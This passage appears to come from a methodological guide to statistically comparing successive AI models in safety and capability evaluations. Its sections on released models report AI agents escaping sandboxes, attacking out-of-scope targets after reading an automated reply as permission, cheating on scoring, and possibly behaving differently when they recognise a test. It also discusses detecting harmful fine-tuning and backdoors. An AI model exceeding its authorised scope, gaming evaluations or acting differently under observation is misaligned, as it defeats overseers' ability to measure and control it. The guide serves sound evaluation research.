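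The null result at 75% was fairly precise, but it held only for the model with reasoning on. Adding stems would have narrowed the interval around 1.2 points without revealing the 30-point change. If customers can shorten or disable a model's reasoning, an evaluator should test the model both with full reasoning and with reasoning reduced or off, and require it to pass both tests. If the tests are independent, each needs about 36% more items to keep an 80% chance that an unchanged model passes both.

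### How far Kaplan's results can be trusted

The study covered two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and most doses had only one training run. Whether reasoning hides as much in larger models is unknown.

The variation between servers matters most for the results with reasoning on, because Kaplan ran those doses on different server instances from the 0% version. Readings of the original model varied by up to about 3 points between instances, and the 2.9-point upper bound does not account for this variation. In the worst case, the true bound would be nearly 6 points, which would fail a 4-point margin, but an error of that size could not explain the gap of almost 30 points between the two settings.

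Kaplan also reports which null results fall within 5 points of zero. He had treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments, but did not fix it as an equivalence bound before measuring. In his earlier study, he set the bound in advance at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Readers with their own margin can still use the later study's confidence intervals, but its 5-point verdicts lack the earlier study's protection against choosing a convenient bound.

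### Why pilot effects should not set the sample size

Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight tests after a preliminary run that compared versions of Qwen on 47 stems covering seven dimensions of behaviour. The 100% version scored only 2.6 points worse overall than the 0% version, and the interval included zero. On self-interest alone, it scored about 18 points worse, with an interval from 7 to 30. He then wrote new stems for the main study, and the difference on those was 12 points.

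Evaluators should expect some shrinkage when they follow up the most striking result, because they are partly selecting for luck. The pilot's interval implies a standard error of about 6 points. If all seven dimensions had the same true change and that much noise, the largest of the seven estimates would exceed the truth by about 8 points on average. The interval includes 12, so chance alone could explain this particular drop.

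The required number of items is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a study can be badly underpowered even when the true difference is only moderately smaller than planned. Suppose an evaluator plans for 80% power to detect 18 points and the true difference is 12. The study then has only 44% of the items it needs, and its power is 46%. The evaluator should plan for the smallest change that would affect the decision, and use the pilot to estimate variances and find faulty items.

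Effects can also be larger than expected. Before the earlier study, Kaplan recorded predictions for two altered models whose loss of quality he had already measured. Both losses were about twice as large as predicted. He attributes this to a different way of sampling answers and the addition of harder mathematical problems. A known change is a good test of whether a method can detect anything, but the size of its effect may differ under new conditions.

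### An earlier audit based on betting

Kaplan's design fixes the number of items in advance. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, had already tried an anytime-valid test on deliberately altered models. It relies on bets, like Usama and Qadir's test, but each bet compares two models:

1. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a tolerance ε for how far behaviour may change.
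2. Both models answer the same prompt, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1. Call the old model's score b and the new model's b′.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier results, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training aims to make the stake grow as fast as possible.
4. The evaluator multiplies the stake by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.
5. If the stake reaches 20, the evaluator declares that behaviour has changed by more than ε, with an error rate of at most 5%. Otherwise, the network trains on the new scores and the test continues.

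The distance between the two models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can produce. If that distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so no permitted network can make the bets favourable.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this distance is slightly smaller than the difference between the two rates, so a tolerance of 0.04 is roughly a 4-point margin in either direction. With a tolerance of zero, rates of 10% and 14%, and independent answers from the two models, a test using the best possible bet would detect the change after about 790 prompts on average. The real test would take longer because the network has to learn the best bet as it goes. The fixed two-sided test needed 1,033 prompts for 80% power.

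Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They measured how toxic the models' text was. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of repetitions. More heavily altered checkpoints needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred.

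They also compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. But each model had only 24 repetitions, so a single false alarm is a rate of 4.2%, and even with no false alarms the upper bound on the true rate would be about 12%. Comparing each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself provides better evidence. These comparisons gave 2 false alarms in 240, both from the same checkpoint.

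The results with a positive tolerance are harder to interpret. For one fine-tuned model, the test raised 3 false alarms in 24 repetitions at two settings of the tolerance. Three or more false alarms would occur about 12% of the time if the true rate were 5%, so this could be chance. Whether they were false alarms also depends on the true distance, which Richter and colleagues had to estimate. For two of the altered Llama checkpoints, the estimated distance from the original kept rising as the network received more data. A tolerance based on such an estimate has the same fault as other margins that change with the data.

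Two comparisons of translation quality show how much the test's result depends on the tolerance. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the tolerance was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from a better translator in nearly all repetitions after 100 prompts. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the examples made a bigger difference, so the tolerance was 0.0604. The test found no change in ten repetitions of up to 600 prompts, although the other model's average translation score was more than 50% higher.

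The first of those detections was an improvement, so an alarm from this test does not necessarily mean that a model has become worse. The test can also miss a change for the worse. Richter and colleagues suggest using it for screening before a full evaluation, and warn that it is not designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare prompt activates.

### Later tests for changed models

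Much of the later work tests whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares one answer from the service with several from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are identical, the service's answer is equally likely to fall at any rank among the trusted answers. The test detected known alterations, including compression and harmful fine-tuning, more reliably than two older tests when all used the same number of queries. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses known alterations of varying size, and its null hypothesis is that the model's parameters have not changed at all.

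Researchers who monitor live services cannot check their results against a known change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 of these services every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities that models assign to single tokens. The researchers therefore reported a change only when the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured false alarms more precisely than Richter and colleagues could, using 2,000 simulated streams of up to 200 queries. A betting test raised false alarms in 0.45% of the unchanged streams and Wald's sequential test in 2.35%, both below the nominal 5%. But when only the temperature changed, the betting test detected the change in 0.95% of streams.

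A new release is always a different model from its predecessor, so these tests of whether two models are the same can't show whether the release is acceptable. They are more useful for confirming that a predecessor accessed through an online service is still the version the evaluator tested before.

Other recent methods extend the betting approach. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) combines evidence from several streams of data. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor choose each new case based on earlier results and sometimes reach a conclusion after about 20 observations. The audit looks for groups of inputs on which performance falls below a fixed threshold, so it doesn't need an earlier model for comparison.

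*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second model with a stored sample of earlier data, which can be as small as 30 observations. This would suit a developer who can no longer run the predecessor. However, the method controls the average time until a false alarm, not the probability of ever raising one, so it is better for monitoring a model after release than for making a single release decision.

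## What comparisons of released models have shown

The true difference between released models is unknown, but readers can still work out which differences each comparison had a reasonable chance of detecting. Published comparisons vary widely in what they could detect, with sample sizes ranging from ten attempts at one simulated attack to more than 54,000 routine coding tasks.

### Ten attempts at one attack

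The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

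The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten runs and the older one in three, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37. A 95% interval for the difference, built from the two checkpoints' Wilson intervals, runs from −12 to +60 percentage points. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes for a significant result. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test with ten runs per model would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. For 80% power, the usual formula gives about 40 runs per model, and Fisher's test, which is more conservative, needs nearly 50. The additional runs would be expensive because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run.

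Even fifty runs would test the checkpoints on only one network, and the newer checkpoint might do no better on others. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial control systems. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value for that comparison is 0.21.

The claim that the newer checkpoint can complete both attacks still holds, because one success is enough to show that. Some important decisions rest on such demonstrations. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity after an investigation in which the model, among other things, built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

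AISI also counted completed steps, which gives more information about each run than a yes-or-no outcome. Mythos Preview completed 22 of 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. The shaded bands in AISI's chart run from the worst run to the best, so they aren't confidence intervals. Such a band tends to widen with more runs, while a confidence interval narrows. For several older models, AISI made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs up to 100 million. If results were normally distributed with a constant spread, having fewer runs would by itself make the band about a third narrower, even though the average would be less certain. For a model with ten runs, dividing the width of the band by ten gives a rough standard error.

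AISI's shorter hacking tasks give a more precise comparison. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives these average pass rates on expert-level tasks:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

All four percentages are multiples of 1/105, which would fit 21 tasks with five runs each. AISI used five runs for expert tasks in April. Assuming this design, Wang's rule for paired variance gives a standard error for the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 of about 6 points if most of the noise comes from runs, and about 10 if most of it comes from the choice of tasks. The 19-point gain is therefore two to three standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement. The 2.8-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview amounts to three extra successes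 in 105 attempts, which is almost no evidence about which model is better.

### When every run succeeds

By December 2026, AISI had a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

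Mathur doesn't give the number of attempts by Sol, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Even if Sol had made only two attempts and failed both, comparing them with 12 successes in 12 runs would give a p-value of 0.01 in Fisher's test. A difference this large doesn't need a large sample, at least if the claim concerns this one network.

The two Astra models, by contrast, both reached the 100% ceiling. Their one-sided 95% lower bounds are 78% and 76%, so their true success rates could still differ by 20 points. An infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, and counting that run as a failure would reduce the model's lower bound to 66%. Excluding the run seems right if the fault was unrelated to the model, but evaluators should make such decisions without knowing how the run was going.

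The two models do differ in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. That difference would matter to an attacker with a limited budget, but the success rates don't show it.

### Opposite results for the same two models

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models attack targets that their instructions put off limits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), in 29.2% of runs GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which it planted malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The test ran in a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off.

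The article doesn't give run counts, so they have to be inferred. If Astra and Sol had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The difference would then be 23 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 38, p = 0.006). That would be good evidence that Astra did worse, though the size of the difference would remain uncertain. Zero attacks in 48 runs by GPT-5.5 would not differ significantly from Sol's three (p = 0.24). These calculations also assume that the runs were independent.

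OpenAI's own comparison of the same two models gave the opposite result. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on a simulation of the company's internal coding work. OpenAI states that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts behind part of that claim. Over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73.

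Although the comparison covers a huge number of tasks, its precision is limited by the number of flags, which was only 107. Astra's flag rate was 47% of Sol's (95% interval 31%–70%). If flags cluster, with a design effect of 2, the interval widens to 26%–83%, which still favours Astra.

The disagreement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The two evaluations sample different situations, and Astra seems to be better in one and worse in the other. Which result matters more depends on how often real use resembles AISI's scenario. Astra's flag rate was 0.07 percentage points lower in OpenAI's simulation, while its attack rate was 23 percentage points higher in AISI's. If one task in 320 resembled AISI's scenario and the rest resembled OpenAI's, the two effects would cancel, so an average over ordinary work can easily hide a large change in a rare situation. This calculation treats a flag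 and a completed attack as equally bad, which favors Astra, and ignores the classifiers that would block many attacks in practice.

### What developers compare and report

Developers compare new models with several kinds of baseline. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic compares Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on its standard safety evaluations and on cybersecurity. It calls the safety results "mixed" and reports that the new model's cybersecurity performance would "meet or exceed" the old one's. For biological weapons, it compares the new model with fixed capability thresholds. For AI research, it judges the model's effect on the company's own progress to be "in line with current trends".

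A trend is a lenient standard for judging a dangerous capability, since a model can match the trend and still be considerably more capable than its predecessor. In the same card, Anthropic also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the increase to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so the most important change in its assessment didn't come from a planned comparison of scores.

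Like "within the margin of error", phrases such as "mixed" and "meet or exceed" leave out how large a worsening the tests could have missed. Readers can estimate this from item counts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most scenarios had no solution except escaping, and Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files placed outside. Treating the results as 1,800 independent scenarios per model gives these intervals:

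| Earlier model | Its rate | Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) minus earlier model (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | −0.2 | −1.4 to +1.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | −2.0 | −3.3 to −0.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | −17.9 | −19.9 to −15.9 |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | −35.9 | −38.3 to −33.5 |

Mythos 5.2 improved on its direct predecessor, Mythos 5.1, by far more than chance could explain. Its score is nearly equal to that of Opus 5.5, and the test is large enough to put the one-sided upper bound on the difference at +0.8 points. Mythos 5.2 would therefore pass a non-inferiority test against Opus 5.5 with a margin of 1 point. If the scenarios came in families of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the bound would be +1.4 points and the model would fail at that margin.

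Anthropic also tested whether models could rediscover 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%, a difference of 8.3 percentage points with an interval of about ±2.3. Help Net Security describes this as a relative increase of 10.2%. Opus 5.5 missed 18.7% of the vulnerabilities and Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4%, a relative decrease of 44%. The difference in percentage points avoids this discrepancy because it is the same for vulnerabilities found and vulnerabilities missed.

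Error bars can also mislead. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo criticizes AI developers because most of the error bars they publish extend one standard error either way, often without a label. An interval of that width contains the true value only about 68% of the time. Google DeepMind reported standard errors for a mathematics system. Anthropic labelled some recent bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval. The label also suggests that the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Arawjo found only one report that used 95% confidence intervals, which came from METR.

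Academic practice is no better. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 papers on benchmarks used any statistical test.

### Why overlapping intervals don't show equality

Readers often decide whether two models differ by checking whether their error bars overlap. For two independent samples with equal standard errors, the check gives these results when the bars just touch:

| Bars show | Difference, in standard errors of the difference | p-value |
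|---|---|---|
| ±1 standard error | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.77 | 0.006 |

The first check is too lenient, and the second is stricter than it looks. Arawjo recommends switching to 95% intervals and notes that they can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

Pairing makes the problem worse, because error bars for separate models don't show how much of their error is shared. Under Wang's rule, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, so two 95% intervals can overlap by half their length while the difference is significant. Bars of one standard error work fairly well in this case, because if they don't overlap, the scores are at least two paired standard errors apart. A developer who wants readers to compare two models should plot the difference with its own interval.

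A harder example is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR estimated horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 (95% interval 117 to 480) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729). The intervals overlap between 170 and 480 minutes.

On a logarithmic scale, the standard errors are about 0.36 and 0.37, and the difference is ln(320/214) = 0.40. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.52, and Opus 4.5's horizon could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.1 times GPT-5's. But both models attempted the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain many tasks that are unusually easy for their length, both estimates are too high. The variance of the difference is

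0.36² + 0.37² − 2r × 0.36 × 0.37,

where r is the correlation between the two errors. With r = 0.5, the ratio of the horizons is still compatible with 1. With r = 0.9, its interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.1, and Opus 4.5 is significantly better. The difference becomes significant when r exceeds about 0.84.

The two published intervals can't show whether the models differ because they don't determine r. Someone with the task-level results could find out by resampling the tasks many times, estimating both horizons from each resample, and recording their ratio. Until then, the overlap is compatible with the models being equal or with one being several times better than the other.

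### Changes hidden inside an average

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) examines how performance on individual questions changed when developers updated two small open models. Cacioli asked each model 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

To decide which questions had changed, he adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error:

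1. For each question, calculate p, the share of ten answers that are correct.
2. Split the ten answers into two halves at random, many times, and measure how well the halves agree across questions. This gives a reliability r between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate each model's measurement error as SD(p) × √(1 − r), then combine the errors of the two versions as the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. Divide the change in p by the combined error. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

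Cacioli set aside more than half of the questions because they were at the floor or the ceiling for both versions. Of the 952 remaining for Llama, 34% improved and 28% deteriorated. Of the 652 remaining for Qwen, 47% improved and 39% deteriorated. The average gains were small because large movements in both directions mostly offset each other.

The method overstates how many questions changed. It uses the same error estimate for every question, although scores vary by chance much more on a question the model answers correctly half the time than on one it nearly always gets right. For Llama, two extra correct answers out of ten count as a reliable change. A question with an unchanged 50% success rate would shift by at least that much, in either direction, about half the time.

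Cacioli tried to check the counts against chance by shuffling the version labels. His 95% limits were 299 changes in one direction for Qwen and 229 for Llama. Tossing a coin for the direction of each changed question, 560 for Qwen and 426 for Llama, would give almost exactly the same limits. The check therefore seems to test whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not whether the questions changed at all. His counts for Llama are also inconsistent, with 426 changed questions in one part of the paper and 591 in another.

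The size of the shifts is better evidence of real change. About 300 of the Llama questions shifted by at least four answers out of ten. Even if every answer to all 952 questions had been a coin toss, chance would have produced only about 110 shifts that large. For Qwen, the median shift among changed questions was nine answers out of ten, which noise between runs can't plausibly explain. The answers to many questions therefore did change, though the exact percentages are unreliable.

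The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but better at law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse only at law. Single runs were a poor guide to which questions had changed. Cacioli compared one answer per question from each Llama version, with random sampling turned off. A quarter of the apparent changes were not reliable by his index, and the comparison missed 42% of the changes that were reliable by the same index.

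When some items change in one direction and others in the opposite direction, a comparison is less precise, because the paired variance depends on the squared change in each item. In the example with 200 harmful requests, the predecessor complied with 20 and the new model with 28, a difference of +4 points. The standard error of that difference is 1.4 points if the new model complied with the same 20 requests and 8 others, but 3.5 points if it complied with 28 entirely different requests.

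The second case may also be more dangerous than the average suggests. Attackers choose the prompts that work, and they have 28 new ones. The 20 requests that the new model now refuses don't make up for this unless attackers are slow to switch prompts. An evaluator should report new failures and new refusals separately, and repeat those items to find out which changes are real. Cacioli studied models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not measure harmful outcomes, so his percentages are not estimates for a large model's refusals.

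### Reusing the predecessor's old results

If an evaluator tests two models under different conditions, the observed difference centres on d + b, where d is the true difference and b is the effect of the difference in conditions. Adding test items narrows the confidence interval around d + b but does not remove b.

Suppose a new model is worse by exactly the 4-point margin, but a change in setup makes it look 2 points better than it is. The false clearance rate then rises from 5% to 34% with 696 items per model, and from 5% to 80% with 2,783.

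Using the predecessor's published score can easily introduce such a bias. In April, AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, while Digital Watch's later comparison gives 68.6% for a model of the same name. The task selection or setup may have changed, or the model may have been run again. The 4.4-point difference between these scores is larger than the 2.8-point difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the later comparison.

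AISI's Zero Energy results will soon have the same problem. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Models that all faced this network can still be compared, although a more capable model may have made better use of the opening. AISI plans to correct the error in the next version. A future model that fails on the corrected version won't necessarily be weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, so AISI would have to rerun Astra on that version to compare the two.

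Even retesting an old model can give misleading results when the developer controls access to it. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An evaluator who assumed the name identified one fixed model would have used the wrong baseline.

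Comparisons from real work are usually even less controlled. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, quoted by Help Net Security, reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities across separate scanning campaigns. Earlier campaigns had already removed many of the easier bugs, which would make the new model look worse than it is. If the later campaign also searched more code or ran for longer, that would make the new model look better than it is.

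### Differences in elicitation

Elicitation means everything evaluators do to get a model to show what it can do, including the prompts, tools and computing budget they give it. UK AISI found that raising the computing limit changes both agents' measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. On The Last Ones, AISI plotted progress against tokens used, so readers can compare models at the same budget. It tested some older models only up to 10 million tokens, so comparing their final scores with Mythos Preview's at 100 million would not separate the models' abilities from the effect of the larger budget.

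Even when two models are given the same budget, the result can depend on how large that budget is. On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so with a 24-hour limit at least half of its runs would have failed, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would have succeeded. An evaluator using that limit could have reported a large gain in capability where AISI found no difference in success rates.

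The appropriate time limit depends on the threat. A well-funded attacker can let a model work for two days, so a 24-hour test would understate the danger from the older model. If the evaluator then used the older model as an accepted reference, the error would affect every later comparison.

Models given identical instructions can also end up being tested under different conditions. In AISI's test of out-of-scope attacks, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security, it sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received the reply. Part of the 23-point difference could therefore come from that reply. AISI could measure its effect by running Astra again with a reply that refuses permission.

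Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope. But the model's 29.2% rate may not hold under other instructions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being evaluated. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same models also left the weakened sandbox much less often than Mythos 5.1, but some of that improvement may have occurred because they suspected a test.

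Test recognition would need a very strong effect to explain the whole drop from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5.2 had the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5.1, it would have gone outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios. To bring that rate down to 3.1%, it would have had to recognise the test and hold back in about 85% of those cases. A smaller effect could still matter for the comparison with Opus 5.5. If Mythos 5.2 held back in half of the cases where it would otherwise have escaped, its underlying rate would be 6.2%, about 3 points worse than that of Opus 5.5, assuming that Opus 5.5 never held back.

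Evidence about the size of this effect is mixed. Kaplan cites work in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. In his own experiments, responses to the questions that looked most like tests changed just as much as responses to the others. He also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. AISI considered awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its supply-chain results. That awareness could bias the results in either direction, because a model that knows no real system is at risk may be more willing to attack.

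Comparing two versions removes this bias only if both recognise the test equally often and change their behaviour in the same way when they do. Evaluators can check the first condition by counting how often each model mentions being tested, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A better check is to repeat some items in a more realistic setting and see whether the difference between the models changes. Evaluators can also repeat items with reasoning switched off. Kaplan found a large change in his fine-tuned model only when he did this.

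### Scoring rules

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. This has become harder as models find unintended ways to pass tests, such as reading the answer from a file they weren't supposed to open. UK AISI reports finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Counting a cheating run as a success may credit a model with skills it doesn't have. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating. Discarding it may remove the hardest tasks, where cheating helps most.

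The choice of how to score cheating can matter far more than sampling error. In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the upper end of METR's sampling interval for GPT-5 is about four times the lower end. If two versions cheat at different rates, changing the scoring rule could reverse their order.

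An evaluator should therefore fix the main scoring rule before testing and apply it to both models, which usually means rescoring the predecessor's saved transcripts. Publishing the difference between the models under each reasonable rule lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the rule. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator should also compare the models' rates of cheating separately, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a skill that the intended task didn't measure.

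## A sample-size plan worked from start to finish

Suppose a developer worries that a new AI agent may log in with passwords it has been told not to use. An evaluator builds small simulated offices and writes three tasks for each. Each task is an item, each office is a family, and the evaluator counts how often the agent uses a forbidden password. The whole example is invented, including the prices.

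The claim to be tested is that the new model's rate is less than 5 points above the predecessor's. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of false clearance if the new model is worse by exactly 5 points, and wants a 90% chance of clearing an unchanged model. The plan makes three assumptions about the noise:

- The true difference between the models varies from item to item with a variance of 0.02.
- Two items from the same office have true differences with a correlation of 0.5.
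- Luck in the runs adds a variance of 0.16 to the difference on an item that each model attempts once.

These values are plausible. For one item with one run per model, the total variance is 0.18, which by Wang's rule is typical of a test where the rate is about 24%. The ratio of the standard error from the items to that from the runs is about one third, which is between the ratios Wang found on MATH500 and SWE-bench.

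With three items per office, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which doubles the item variance to 0.04. It does not apply to the run variance, because luck in one run is assumed to be unrelated to luck in another. For T items and K runs per item by each model,

variance of the mean difference = (0.04 + 0.16/K) / T

and the non-inferiority formula gives

T = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.04 + 0.16/K) / 0.05² ≈ 3,426 × (0.04 + 0.16/K).

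### How many items and how many runs

Suppose a new item costs $200 to write and check, and a run costs $25. The evaluator rounds the number of items up to a multiple of three so every office is complete.

| Runs per item for each model | Items needed | Items in whole offices | Total runs, both models | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 686 | 687 | 1,374 | $171,750 |
| 2 | 412 | 414 | 1,656 | $124,200 |
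| 3 | 320 | 321 | 1,926 | $112,350 |
| 4 | 275 | 276 | 2,208 | $110,400 |
| 6 | 229 | 231 | 2,772 | $115,500 |
| 10 | 192 | 192 | 3,840 | $134,400 |
| Unlimited | 138 | 138 | – | – |

Four runs per item is cheapest, and three to six runs cost at most 5% more. The plan needs at least 138 items, however many runs each item gets.

The best number of runs also follows from a formula in Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a study of 16 models on 99 programming problems. In a comparison, each extra run per item means one run by each model, so the formula becomes

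K = √[(run variance × price of an item) / (item variance × price of two runs)].

The best number of runs per item here is √[(0.16 × 200) / (0.04 × 50)] = 4. If an item cost $2,000 instead of $200, the best number would be about 12. If the evaluator already had enough suitable items, one run each would be cheapest, at $34,350 for 687 items.

The variances in this formula should come from the differences between two models' scores. Zhou and colleagues measured the scores of single models and found that the variance between runs was only about 0.28 times the variance between problems. The ratio can be far higher in a paired comparison, and it is 4 in the office example. An evaluator who used 0.28 there would choose one run per item and spend 56% more than necessary.

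Sometimes the evaluator runs out of items before using up the budget. Messing simulated this on MMLU with a pool of 200 questions, 30 of which went into a pilot. His method first used the remaining 170 questions, then spent the rest of the budget on new prompt wordings. A strategy that only added questions stopped improving once it had used them all.

### If the new model is slightly worse

The 276-item design has 90% power only if the true difference is zero. Its standard error is 1.70 points, so the new model passes if the observed difference is below 2.2 points. The chance of passing falls quickly as the true difference grows:

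| True difference (points) | Chance that the new model passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| +1 | 76% |
| +2 | 55% |
| +3 | 32% |
| +4 | 15% |
| +5 | 5% |

If the new model is truly 2 points worse, restoring 90% power takes 762 items with four runs each, at a cost of $304,800.

A developer who expects a small worsening should decide whether clearing such a model is worth nearly three times the sample size. If so, the plan should assume a true difference of +2 points from the start. Otherwise, the developer accepts that a model 2 points worse will fail the test almost half the time, even though it is within the margin.

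### If the evaluator treats every run as independent

An evaluator who overlooks both the offices and the repeated items would treat each pair of runs as a separate observation with a variance of 0.18. With four runs per item, the apparent variance per item is 0.18/4 = 0.045, and the formula gives 155 items instead of 275.

If the evaluator makes the same mistake in the analysis, the calculated standard error is 1.70 points, as planned, but the true one is 2.27. The new model still passes if the observed difference is below 2.2 points, so a model that is exactly 5 points worse passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

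The error grows with more runs per item. With ten runs per item, the mistaken plan uses 62 items and has a false clearance rate of about 18%. Errors this large can occur in practice. When Zhou and colleagues pooled five runs per problem as if they were independent, the intervals for performance on new problems were about half as wide as they should have been. A standard error too small by the same factor would raise false clearance from 5% to about 21%.

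An evaluator who mistakenly plans for 155 items can still analyse the results correctly by using a clustered standard error. The false clearance rate then stays near 5%, but an unchanged model passes only 71% of the time.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit code, describes a planning mistake of this kind. Its original calculation treated 42 pairs of pilot results as independent and gave a target of 55 pairs per model. But the study's power depended on its 36 tasks, and no one had calculated how many tasks it needed.

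### Estimating the variances

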